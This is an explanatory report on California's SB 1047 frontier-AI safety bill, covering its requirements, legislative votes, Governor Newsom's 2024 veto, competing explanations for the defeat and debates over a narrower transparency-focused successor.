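# What AI safety advocates learned from the defeat of California's SB 1047

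## The bill, the veto and the people who had to learn from it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

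A state bill drew this much attention because it would have applied to much of the AI industry. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* described the bill as one of the first significant AI regulations in the United States. For people who work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of severe harm from advanced AI, the veto was a defeat at the last step, and they have argued since about what to learn from it.

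### What the bill required

The duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. A company that trained such a model further also became a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Policy writers call models of this class frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, and the laws identify them mainly by computing power.

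The bill focused on a few kinds of very large harm, which it called "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered losses on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other comparably serious harms. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

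Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, which it would publish with redactions. Before release it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement to the attorney general, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees could report concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and the company could not retaliate. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not apply to open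 models that programmers had downloaded and ran on their own machines.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing for damages, court orders and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers, and it created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations that a state agency would write.

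### Liability, reasonable care, transparency and preemption

Much of the later quarrel among advocates turns on four legal ideas, none of them peculiar to AI.

Liability is legal responsibility for harm that one's product causes. If a space heater catches fire in normal use, its maker may have to pay for the damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster, and the developer could not have used a contract to shift that liability to its customers.

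The final text of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, which means the precautions a sensible person or firm would take in the circumstances. A grocer who promptly mops up spilled milk and puts out a warning sign has taken reasonable care, even if somebody still slips. Earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance", and the wording changed only in August, according to Tech Policy Press. Under the final text, courts would have weighed four things: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a company could have followed its own protocol exactly and still lost in court because the protocol was poor.

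A transparency law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but it creates no new liability for harm. Calorie labeling works similarly, since a chain restaurant must post the calorie count but may sell the food whatever the count is. SB 1047 contained many transparency requirements, including published protocols, audit reports and incident reports. A drafter could therefore remove the duty of care and still have a bill left, which became important in 2025.

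Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state law on the same subject. For example, a state cannot require its own version of the Nutrition Facts box on packaged food because Congress has reserved that label for federal rules. SB 1047 stated that it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. This conceded little in 2024 because Congress had yet to pass any significant law on AI, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* noted while the bill awaited Newsom's decision.

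### Sponsors, opponents and votes

In California, an outside organisation can co-sponsor a bill by formally backing it and helping the author draft and negotiate it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three co-sponsors in its analysis of SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the only one that came out of the technical AI safety world, is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research non-profit. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. Economic Security California Action works on economic policy and is often referred to by the name of the national organisation it belongs to, Economic Security Project Action.

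IAPP reported that former researchers from OpenAI and Google championed the bill, while its critics included technology companies and some of California's members of Congress. The California Chamber of Commerce led a business coalition against it. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, five days before they voted, called the bill "fundamentally flawed", said amendments could not fix it, and asked for a national approach instead of a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill, but Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got some of them, wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", The Verge reported.

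Published accounts disagree about the final votes, so this report uses the official record. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records that the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to the legislative history that FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces with the Senate's journal page. In May the Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1. Eight more senators voted no in August than in May, even though the bill had become milder.

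In the Assembly, 77 members voted on the housing bill immediately before SB 1047 in the journal, but only 64 voted on SB 1047. Thirteen members who had voted on housing therefore cast no vote on AI. Because a bill needs a majority of all 80 seats to pass, not voting has the same effect as voting no, without the awkwardness of opposing the bill openly.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, though CalMatters, a California news site, says it rarely does. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were enough to meet the threshold of 27, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. The veto itself was not unusual, since Newsom rejected nearly 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 bills that reached him that year.

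### The veto message

Newsom's term ran until January 2027, so any second bill in the next two years would also go to him. His stated reasons for the veto therefore mattered in practice, whether or not they were sincere.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, first challenged the bill's size threshold, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing that went into a model or on the risk it poses. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to revise the computing threshold by 2027, and every year after, to track the models that posed significant risk. But Newsom had a case, because the agency couldn't change the $100 million floor, and a dangerous but inexpensive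 model would have stayed outside the law until the legislature changed the floor.

He then objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Its standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" so long as a large system performed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, disagreed. He argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a state can either make developers build the system safely, or let them build it unsafely and then restrict what people may do with it, with no means of enforcing the restriction on the users or on the system. The disagreement seems to depend on which harm one has in mind. Biased hiring software does its damage in hiring, so a rule about hiring can address it. But a general-purpose model that can help somebody make a pathogen has that ability in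 every setting, including those a regulator would consider trivial.

It is hard to see how a revised bill could have met both objections and kept its basic design. Its drafters would have had to bring more developers under the law to cover small models, while exempting many uses to spare basic functions. Doing both would have meant replacing the computing threshold with regulation by use, which was roughly the approach SB 1047's supporters thought could not work for catastrophic risk.

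Newsom's remaining complaint was about evidence. He would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body then preparing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies, then studying AI threats to the state's critical infrastructure. He added that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks.

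On other matters he sided with Wiener. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security side of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence and science. The Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, held that the matter belonged in Washington.

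Newsom's veto message did not mention liability, reasonable care, audits or the shutdown requirement, though these were the parts of the bill that would have burdened developers most. Supporters could read the message as an invitation to come back with better evidence, or as cover for a decision he had made for other reasons.

The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reported that on the day of the veto Newsom enlisted leaders in the field to help the state with AI safeguards. Their report later contributed to SB 53, the transparency law he signed exactly a year after the veto.

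### What was left to argue about

CalChamber (2024) welcomed the veto of what it called "unworkable restrictions" on AI development. The co-sponsors released statements alongside Wiener's through the California State Senate. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the decision an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety and said of the movement behind the bill that "we're just getting started".

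It was less obvious what advocates should do next. One possibility was to return with a narrower bill that kept the disclosure rules and dropped liability. Whether that would be a first step or a surrender depended on what legislators would do after passing a weak law, which advocates could only guess. Another was to work with unions, artists and parents' groups, which had their own grievances against the AI industry and far more members than the safety groups, but did not necessarily want the same laws. Some advocates thought their side had been too timid in public and should talk openly about human extinction, where the bill's text had kept to weapons, cyberattacks and crimes. Others expected such talk to frighten off the moderate legislators they needed. After Newsom's remark about acting alone, advocates also had to consider whether to press on in the states or save their effort for Congress,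 which might preempt state laws. The companies that had fought SB 1047 would have a great deal of money to spend on fighting the next bill, so advocates had to decide whether to bargain with them beforehand or prepare to beat them.

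## What advocates thought had killed the bill

Which of these courses made sense depended on why Newsom had vetoed a bill that both houses passed by wide margins. Supporters who thought donors had talked him out of signing it had little reason to redraft it, while those who blamed the drafting had less need to seek money and allies.

### Donors, lobbyists and a borrowed argument

The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Newsom owed favours to the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against SB 1047. By his account, Conway had helped organise the tech industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom from office and had given $200,000 of his own money. Alexander suspected something similar of Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other Silicon Valley opponents of the bill. He admitted that he did not fully understand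 why Conway cared so much. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* offers a possible motive, since Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, though Anthropic ended up mildly in favour of the bill.

Parts of this are on the public record. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the public campaign against the bill, hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant. Lobbying totals are weaker evidence, because the nearly $800,000 that Meta and Google together spent in the first half of 2024 also covered dozens of other policies. Days before the veto, Newsom said that a bill like this one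 "depends on who the last person on the call was".

Michaël Trazzi, who made a half-hour documentary about the bill, traced how one argument against it spread. Andreessen Horowitz first warned of damage to open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, then wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate the open-source community. Members of Congress cited Li in a letter opposing the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li in her own statement. Alexander quoted the observation that none of them mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's startup.

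Fortune (2024) reported that on 17 September, with the bill on his desk, Newsom expressed concern about its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". By then the claim about shutdown was wrong, because the final text exempted downloaded copies.

This shows how the argument spread, but not that it persuaded anybody, and Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message. There was also a sounder version of the argument. According to Roll Call (2024), the members of Congress also wrote that developers could not reasonably be expected to control what users do with their products, an objection that does not depend on the shutdown clause. Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center research fellow and persistent critic of the bill, made a similar point on a podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024). Even with downloaded copies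 exempt from the shutdown rule, Ball could not see how a company could release a far more capable open model under the bill. Trazzi also met startup founders whose worry about open source seemed genuine.

A larger problem for the lobbying explanation is that the same companies had failed to stop the bill in the legislature. *Why didn't industry succeed in killing SB1047*, a forum post from before the veto, suggested among other explanations that the industry had less power than people assumed or had begun its opposition too late. Its writer had expected a bill with such opponents to die within its first three committees. The veto fits a narrower theory, that the industry could persuade the governor but not a majority of the 120 legislators.

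Even Newsom did not always do what the tech industry wanted. The same year he vetoed SB 1047, he signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of a trade group whose members included Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. But he also twice vetoed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required human operators in heavy self-driving trucks. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Jeremy White and Lara Korte, Politico, 2024) quoted the investor Kim-Mai Cutler, who noted that tech drives the largest swings in California's income tax revenue. If Newsom worried about that, he might have vetoed SB 1047 even without hearing from Conway.

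### Whether to believe the veto message

Few supporters believed Newsom's stated reasons for the veto, least of all his objection that the bill ignored smaller models. Alexander pointed out that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would cover only large companies, and that supporters had gladly given them. He doubted that anyone wanted the bill to fail because it spared small developers. Zvi Mowshowitz also rejected the veto message as incoherent. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had his own doubts about the bill, said on the podcast that he found Mowshowitz's analysis helpful.

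Newsom's earlier remarks support the advocates. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said on 17 September, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Twelve days later he objected that the bill covered too few models. The two concerns are compatible, but he had publicly raised only the first while deciding on the bill.

Ball agreed that the message was full of contradictions but thought Newsom was right about the threshold. His evidence was o1, a family of models that OpenAI had released in mid-September. Developers had mostly improved models by using more computing power to train them, and SB 1047 measured that training computation. OpenAI improved o1's answers by having it write out thousands of words of reasoning first, which took extra computing power when somebody used the model. Ball said the o1 models had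 the best benchmark scores on the market but apparently would not have fallen under the bill.

This is a good argument for a better way of identifying dangerous models. It is a weaker argument for Newsom's preferred alternative, which was to base rules on how people deploy AI. Ball accepted part of Newsom's criticism of the bill but rejected that alternative. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, he warned that rules for each use would bury ordinary businesses in paperwork.

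Ball did take Newsom at his word about wanting to regulate AI, noting that Newsom, by his own count, had signed 17 other AI bills that session. Strange Loop Canon, another newsletter, took the veto message to mean that Newsom did not mind regulating early but objected to regulating general capabilities instead of uses. Teri Olle, who directed the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, trusted Newsom less. When he named Li as one of the leaders of his new expert group, Olle told Politico that it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents in charge of safety rules, and doubted that anything meaningful would result.

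Olle was too pessimistic on that point, since the group's report contributed to SB 53. But SB 53 also defines frontier models mainly by computing power, which is hard to explain if the size threshold was why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the year before. His demand for evidence is a more plausible reason, given how he used the report.

### Faults in the bill

In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler and Klaus (2024) argued that SB 1047 became a "lightning rod" partly because of its text. They pointed to perjury penalties in the first version, which they thought arguably unnecessary, and to comparatively unfamiliar legal language that might have had far-reaching effects on open models.

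The penalty for perjury, or lying under oath, would not have applied to a company that told the truth, but it put the threat of prosecution into a bill about software. Y Combinator, a large startup investor, later claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Transformer reported that Wiener called this "categorically false".

The dates fit this explanation poorly. Bustamante records that Wiener removed the perjury penalty and a proposed state division for frontier models on 15 August, six weeks before the veto. The switch to "reasonable care", one of the most familiar phrases in American law, came the same month. If the early drafting did harm, it must have given the bill a bad reputation that outlasted the amendments. Senate opposition grew over the summer, which is consistent with this but equally consistent with a lobbying campaign that started late.

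Ball put more weight on how slowly the sponsors compromised. He said their willingness to change core provisions had been "really quite lacking until the very end", so critics felt they were repeating themselves for months. Some of the late fixes were simple. He said the whistleblower protections originally covered janitors and cafeteria staff at AI companies, and were narrowed only after a letter from Anthropic.

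Other problems remained in the final text. A developer would be held responsible for a disaster its model had "materially enabled", and Ball thought nobody knew what that meant. He also thought the bill was too big. The requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers, for example, would have been a major measure by itself, but hardly anyone discussed it.

Alexander replied that supporters had already watered the bill down and that the large companies had ignored the concessions. He wanted Ball to show that some opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker version. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all stayed opposed, which suggests that they, at least, wanted more than tidier drafting.

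In Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the industry especially did not want to be liable for harms its models caused, but could not say so openly and therefore made other arguments. Kohler and Klaus point out, however, that AI developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary accident law, so the bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. It did let the state sue a company for failing to test a model, even if no one had been hurt yet. If Lovely was right, changing the rest of the bill would not have satisfied the companies while the liability provisions remained.

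### A popular bill and an ambitious governor

Many observers expected Newsom to run for president. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering tech donors would frighten anyone considering a presidential run within four to eight years. Unlike Alexander's theory, this explanation depends on future favours, so it would apply even to a governor who owed Conway nothing.

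Another point in its favor is that people proposed it before Newsom made his decision. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum discussion, one commenter argued that Newsom wanted to be president and so cared more about national politics than state legislators did. The commenter guessed that legislators had probably resented Pelosi's interference. Another participant asked for evidence to support an estimate so far above Newsom's usual veto rate of about 15 percent.

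Ambition could just as easily have led Newsom to sign the bill, since it was popular and Hollywood actors and a major union supported it.

The bill's popularity in polls depended on who ran them. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported in August that 28 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. The question included the claim that small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument for the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, had found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.

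To settle the matter, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, agreed the wording of a new poll with Ball. The main question listed what the bill would do, then gave the opponents' argument that it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The pollsters questioned 1,018 likely voters online on 13 and 14 September, and the margin of error was 3.5 points. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. Support was 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans.

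That lead is far too large to be sampling error, and a hostile critic had approved the question. But when the pollsters named prominent people on each side and gave their arguments, only 48 percent agreed more with the supporters, while 33 percent agreed more with the opponents and 19 percent were unsure. Support had also more than doubled in the about five weeks between Rosenblatt's question and the agreed one. The bill changed in that time, but it seems more likely that most people had no settled opinion and were reacting to whatever the pollster had just told them.

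The bill's popularity did not decide its fate because most of its supporters had other issues to vote on. AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues, meaning that fewer voters had it in mind when they chose a candidate. A politician can safely disappoint a majority that will have forgotten the matter by the next election. Investors who had followed the bill for months were much more likely to remember. Newsom also could not run for governor again, so Californians could not punish him in the next governor's race.

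### What share prices could reveal

Opponents had said the bill would devastate the AI industry. Alexander proposed to test this claim with the stock market. If investors believed it, AI shares should have jumped when trading opened after the veto, on Monday 30 September.

How much share prices should have jumped after the veto depends on how surprised investors were. The day before, prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave the bill about a 33 percent chance of becoming law. Share prices would already have fallen by about a third of the damage investors expected from the law, and the veto would have reversed that fall. If investors expected the law to cut a company's value by 30 percent, its shares should have risen by about 11 percent.

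Alexander found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5 percent on average, as did the NASDAQ. He compared this with Uber, whose shares he said rose 35 percent when California voters undid the state's rules on gig workers. If the bill had threatened AI companies with damage on that scale, their shares should have risen about 12 percent.

Smaller damage would have been much harder to see, because share prices diverge from the index every day for company-specific reasons. If we roughly assume that a group of four such companies typically diverges from the index by 1 percent in a day, only a gap of 2 percent or more would stand out. The table gives the expected rise after the veto, first using Alexander's odds and then assuming investors had given the bill only a 10 percent chance.

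| Loss in company value if the bill became law | Expected rise, 33% chance of signature | Expected rise, 10% chance of signature |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Given Alexander's odds, one day of trading could have revealed only a loss of about 6 percent or more, which is $120 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. The test would have missed a law that cost such a company $20 billion, even though its shareholders would have considered that law very bad.

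The odds are shaky. On Polymarket, the main prediction market for the bill, 519 traders bet a total of only about $554,000, according to Struct, which tracks such bets. Professional investors may have been surer of a veto, which Politico called one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. If investors put the chance of signature at 10 percent, only a loss of about 20 percent or more would have shown up.

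The four companies also had less at stake than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and the startups had no publicly traded shares, and Alexander's group left out Meta, whose open models the bill would have affected most. He answered that Nvidia sells chips to the startups and would have suffered with them, yet its shares rose less than the NASDAQ. This is a fair reply to the claim that the bill would have devastated the industry, but it doesn't rule out moderate harm to small companies, which make up a small part of Nvidia's business.

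Mowshowitz suggested a second test, which was whether AI shares moved when the bill's chances changed. Polymarket's odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on 17 September, the day of Newsom's "chilling effect" remark, and AI shares did not noticeably move. But the talk began at 3 pm in San Francisco, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024), two hours after the New York exchanges had closed. Nobody could have traded on the remark in that day's session, so the relevant prices are those of 18 September.

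The part of the test that holds up shows that investors with money at risk did not expect SB 1047 to wreck the largest AI companies. This weakens the argument that Newsom had to veto the bill to save the industry, but it doesn't show whether he believed that argument.

### Choosing a strategy

Supporters who blamed donors could conclude that they needed enough money and allies to make a veto politically damaging, or that they should give up whatever the donors most disliked, which according to Lovely was liability. Alexander was open to either approach. He proposed comparing what critics like Ball would offer with what the left would offer, and taking the better deal.

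Advocates who took the veto message at face value had the slower task of supplying the evidence Newsom had asked for and working with his experts, including those who had opposed the bill. The risk was that he really would insist on regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

Those who blamed the bill itself favored writing a smaller one and compromising sooner. Ball recommended trying SB 1047's audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules separately. He expected an honest effort on any one of them to produce something sensible.

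If Newsom was thinking of running for president, advocates had to make voters care enough about AI to offset the influence of donors, or bring him a bill he could sign without angering those donors. They could also try states whose governors had different ambitions. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put more of the blame on advocates' reluctance to say how dangerous they thought AI was.

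A narrower bill without new liability appealed to people with different explanations of the veto. It would remove what Lovely thought the companies feared, alienate fewer of an ambitious governor's donors, and give critics of the drafting less to criticise. Newsom signed such a bill a year later, but because this was consistent with all three explanations, it could not show which was right.

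## The case for returning with a narrower bill

In the months after the veto, several people who had opposed SB 1047, or had backed it with reservations, advised its supporters to ask for less next time, but they disagreed about what to give up. Dean Ball wanted disclosure requirements without new liability. In July 2024, Anthropic had instead wanted a law that let companies write their own safety plans but held them liable for a disaster if the plan was poor.

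### What to keep

Under Ball's plan to take up audits, whistleblower protections and disclosure one at a time, a legislator who liked the whistleblower rules could support them without accepting the liability clause. Ball had expressed doubts about audits in August, writing in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that they might be a good idea in the long run but were a job for the federal government.

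Ball left them out of his next proposal, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published in TIME two weeks after the veto. He wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about SB 1047. It argued that the public could not sensibly decide whether to regulate AI while only a few companies knew what they were building. Under the plan, a company would announce when a model first reached a major new capability, without revealing how. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow and a redacted version of its "safety case", the argument for why its models won't cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve the safety case. For whistleblower protections, the two suggested starting from SB 1047's final wording, which they thought close to ideal. Ball had said that this part of the bill once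 covered janitors, so amending it had won over a critic on at least that point.

None of these measures would have stopped a company from releasing a model with a weak safety case. The article even left open whether they should be law or voluntary commitments.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted somewhat more. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog after the veto, Clark described the core of SB 1047 as making developers write "meaningful security and safety policies" and "ensuring some way of checking" that they followed them.

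Clark's core was smaller than the one Anthropic had defended in the summer. In its 23 July letter to the legislature, Anthropic (2024) wanted to preserve a published plan, honesty about the plan, and an incentive to make it work. The incentive was liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic treated as central to its proposal. In its 21 August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) listed liability as one of several possible incentives, alongside private regulators and insurance rules. In October, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* did not mention liability by name. The company still thought disclosure alone was too weak, because a developer could "simply declare very weak safety and security practices", but it now cared less about the mechanism than about finding a bill that enough people would support.

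Kohler and Klaus offered a reason to stop fighting over liability altogether. Tort law, the ordinary law of accidents, already required reasonable care, so they thought the next debate should be about what a careful developer does. For now, each company decides this privately and learns in court, after an accident, whether it was right. They therefore wanted to keep the audits. Independent checks on whether disclosures were accurate and basic controls worked could help a standard of care develop.

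If SB 1047 mostly clarified existing liability, a bill without a liability clause gives up less than it seems to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* lists what the bill would have changed after a disaster. Courts could have judged the company by its safety plan and risk assessment, and the attorney general would have had a clear right to sue. A transparency law would still provide the plan, but it might not warn companies that they could be held liable. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor quoted in Gary Marcus's *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, agreed that the bill mostly clarified existing liability, but said the law can't deter people who don't know it applies to them.

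Opponents rejected the claim that the clause was only a clarification. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, which Bailey (2024) wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, compared it to penalising carmakers for accidents. Ball imagined a 1984 law that made computer makers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Anthropic had used nearly the same example to argue the opposite, writing that a laptop maker can't prevent a terrorist from using its laptop, but a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse. On that reasoning, a developer's liability should depend on how well such training holds up. The training works best for models that a company runs on its own machines. Ball pointed out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The liability clause would therefore have hurt open models most.

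### "That already was the compromise"

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summed up his reply to Ball with a slogan he credited to socialists: "That already was the compromise". He thought it was up to Ball to identify any hidden group of opponents who would accept a slightly weaker bill.

The main concessions came in June and August. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the June round, and Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, listed the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

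| Complaint | What Wiener changed | Month (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The law would soon catch smaller developers | Exempted models that cost $100 million or less in computing to train | June |
| Nobody can shut down an open model | Exempted openly licensed models from the shutdown duty | June |
| People who adapt open models would take on heavy duties | Exempted anyone spending less than $10 million on further training | August |
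| Developers could face prosecution for perjury | Removed the perjury penalty | August |
| A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would add bureaucracy | Dropped it and gave its main duties to an existing agency | August |
| "Reasonable assurance" asked too much of developers | Substituted "reasonable care" | August |
| The state could punish a company before any harm | Limited civil penalties to actual harm or imminent danger | August |

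Anthropic changed its position the most. In July it did not support the bill, and promised to do so only if Wiener made every change it asked for. He met it about halfway, by Anthropic's estimate. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted extended to 15 days, and the requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers, which it had wanted removed. Anthropic still came out mildly in favour, though it said it was not certain.

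Wiener had hoped for more from the amendments. He believed he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. Within days, OpenAI announced that it opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024). Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill that month and described the decision as a "tough call", but he had worried about AI for years, so the amendments may not have affected his decision.

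Other opponents noticed the changes but still objected to the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed them as "window dressing", according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. A lawyer for the firm had objected to the $100 million threshold, saying many startups already raised that much to train AI. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* granted that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", chiefly on criminal liability, but still opposed it.

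Ball is the most revealing case, because he had wanted a compromise. He thought Anthropic's July letter was sensible. As he read it, the proposal would have made a company liable if its safety plan was weaker than its peers' plans and the weakness led to a catastrophe. Under Wiener's version, a court would weigh the plan as only one of several factors, which Ball feared would amount in practice to liability without fault. He also thought the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name". But he admitted that part of his reaction might come from facing "any compromise" on a bill he had always considered fundamentally flawed, which is strong evidence for Alexander's view.

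Some opponents, however, were of the kind Alexander thought did not exist. Four days after the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that they still opposed the bill and thought the evidence too thin for such a restrictive law. But they acknowledged "great improvements", welcomed the new public reporting, and said they would support the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. These measures come close to Ball's list. Lofgren and Eshoo might still not have supported a second state bill, since they also believed that California should leave the subject of SB 1047 to Congress.

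Concessions can't win over opponents who object to provisions a bill doesn't contain. Brookings attributed some of the disagreement over SB 1047 to possible misrepresentations of its text. In mid-August, for example, members of Congress were still citing Fei-Fei Li's article about the shutdown duty, two months after Wiener had exempted open models from that duty. The amendments also disappointed some supporters. Marcus, who continued to back the bill, wrote that the August changes "broke my heart" because the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. He overstated this a little, since the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous violation.

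Anthropic thought the opposition to SB 1047 came largely from provisions that had little to do with safety. By the end of August 2024, Wiener had removed several of these, including a rule on uniform pricing, but most of the large companies still opposed the bill. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's view. Anthropic complained that the bill's proponents had underrated the burden on companies "until very late in the process", and by then opponents had spent months publicly committing themselves to opposing it. A bill that started with SB 1047's final provisions might have been received differently. Wiener also never offered to drop liability, so the summer of 2024 could not show how much doing so would have reduced opposition.

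### Asking for more

Gabriel Weil, who teaches tort law at Touro University, thought even the early version of SB 1047 was too weak. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, written in May before the main amendments, Weil (2024) praised the bill's precautions but objected that a developer would be liable only for failing to take them. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so a company could do everything the law required and still cause a catastrophe. The state would then have to prove that the company's safety plan was inadequate, even if nobody had thought of a better one.

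Weil wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this to blasting and crop dusting, because they are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people do them carefully. Weil thought training the largest models fit this description, though he expected some judges to balk at treating software this way. He answered the objection about innovation by arguing that a system worth more to society than the harm it does should still be profitable after its developer pays for that harm.

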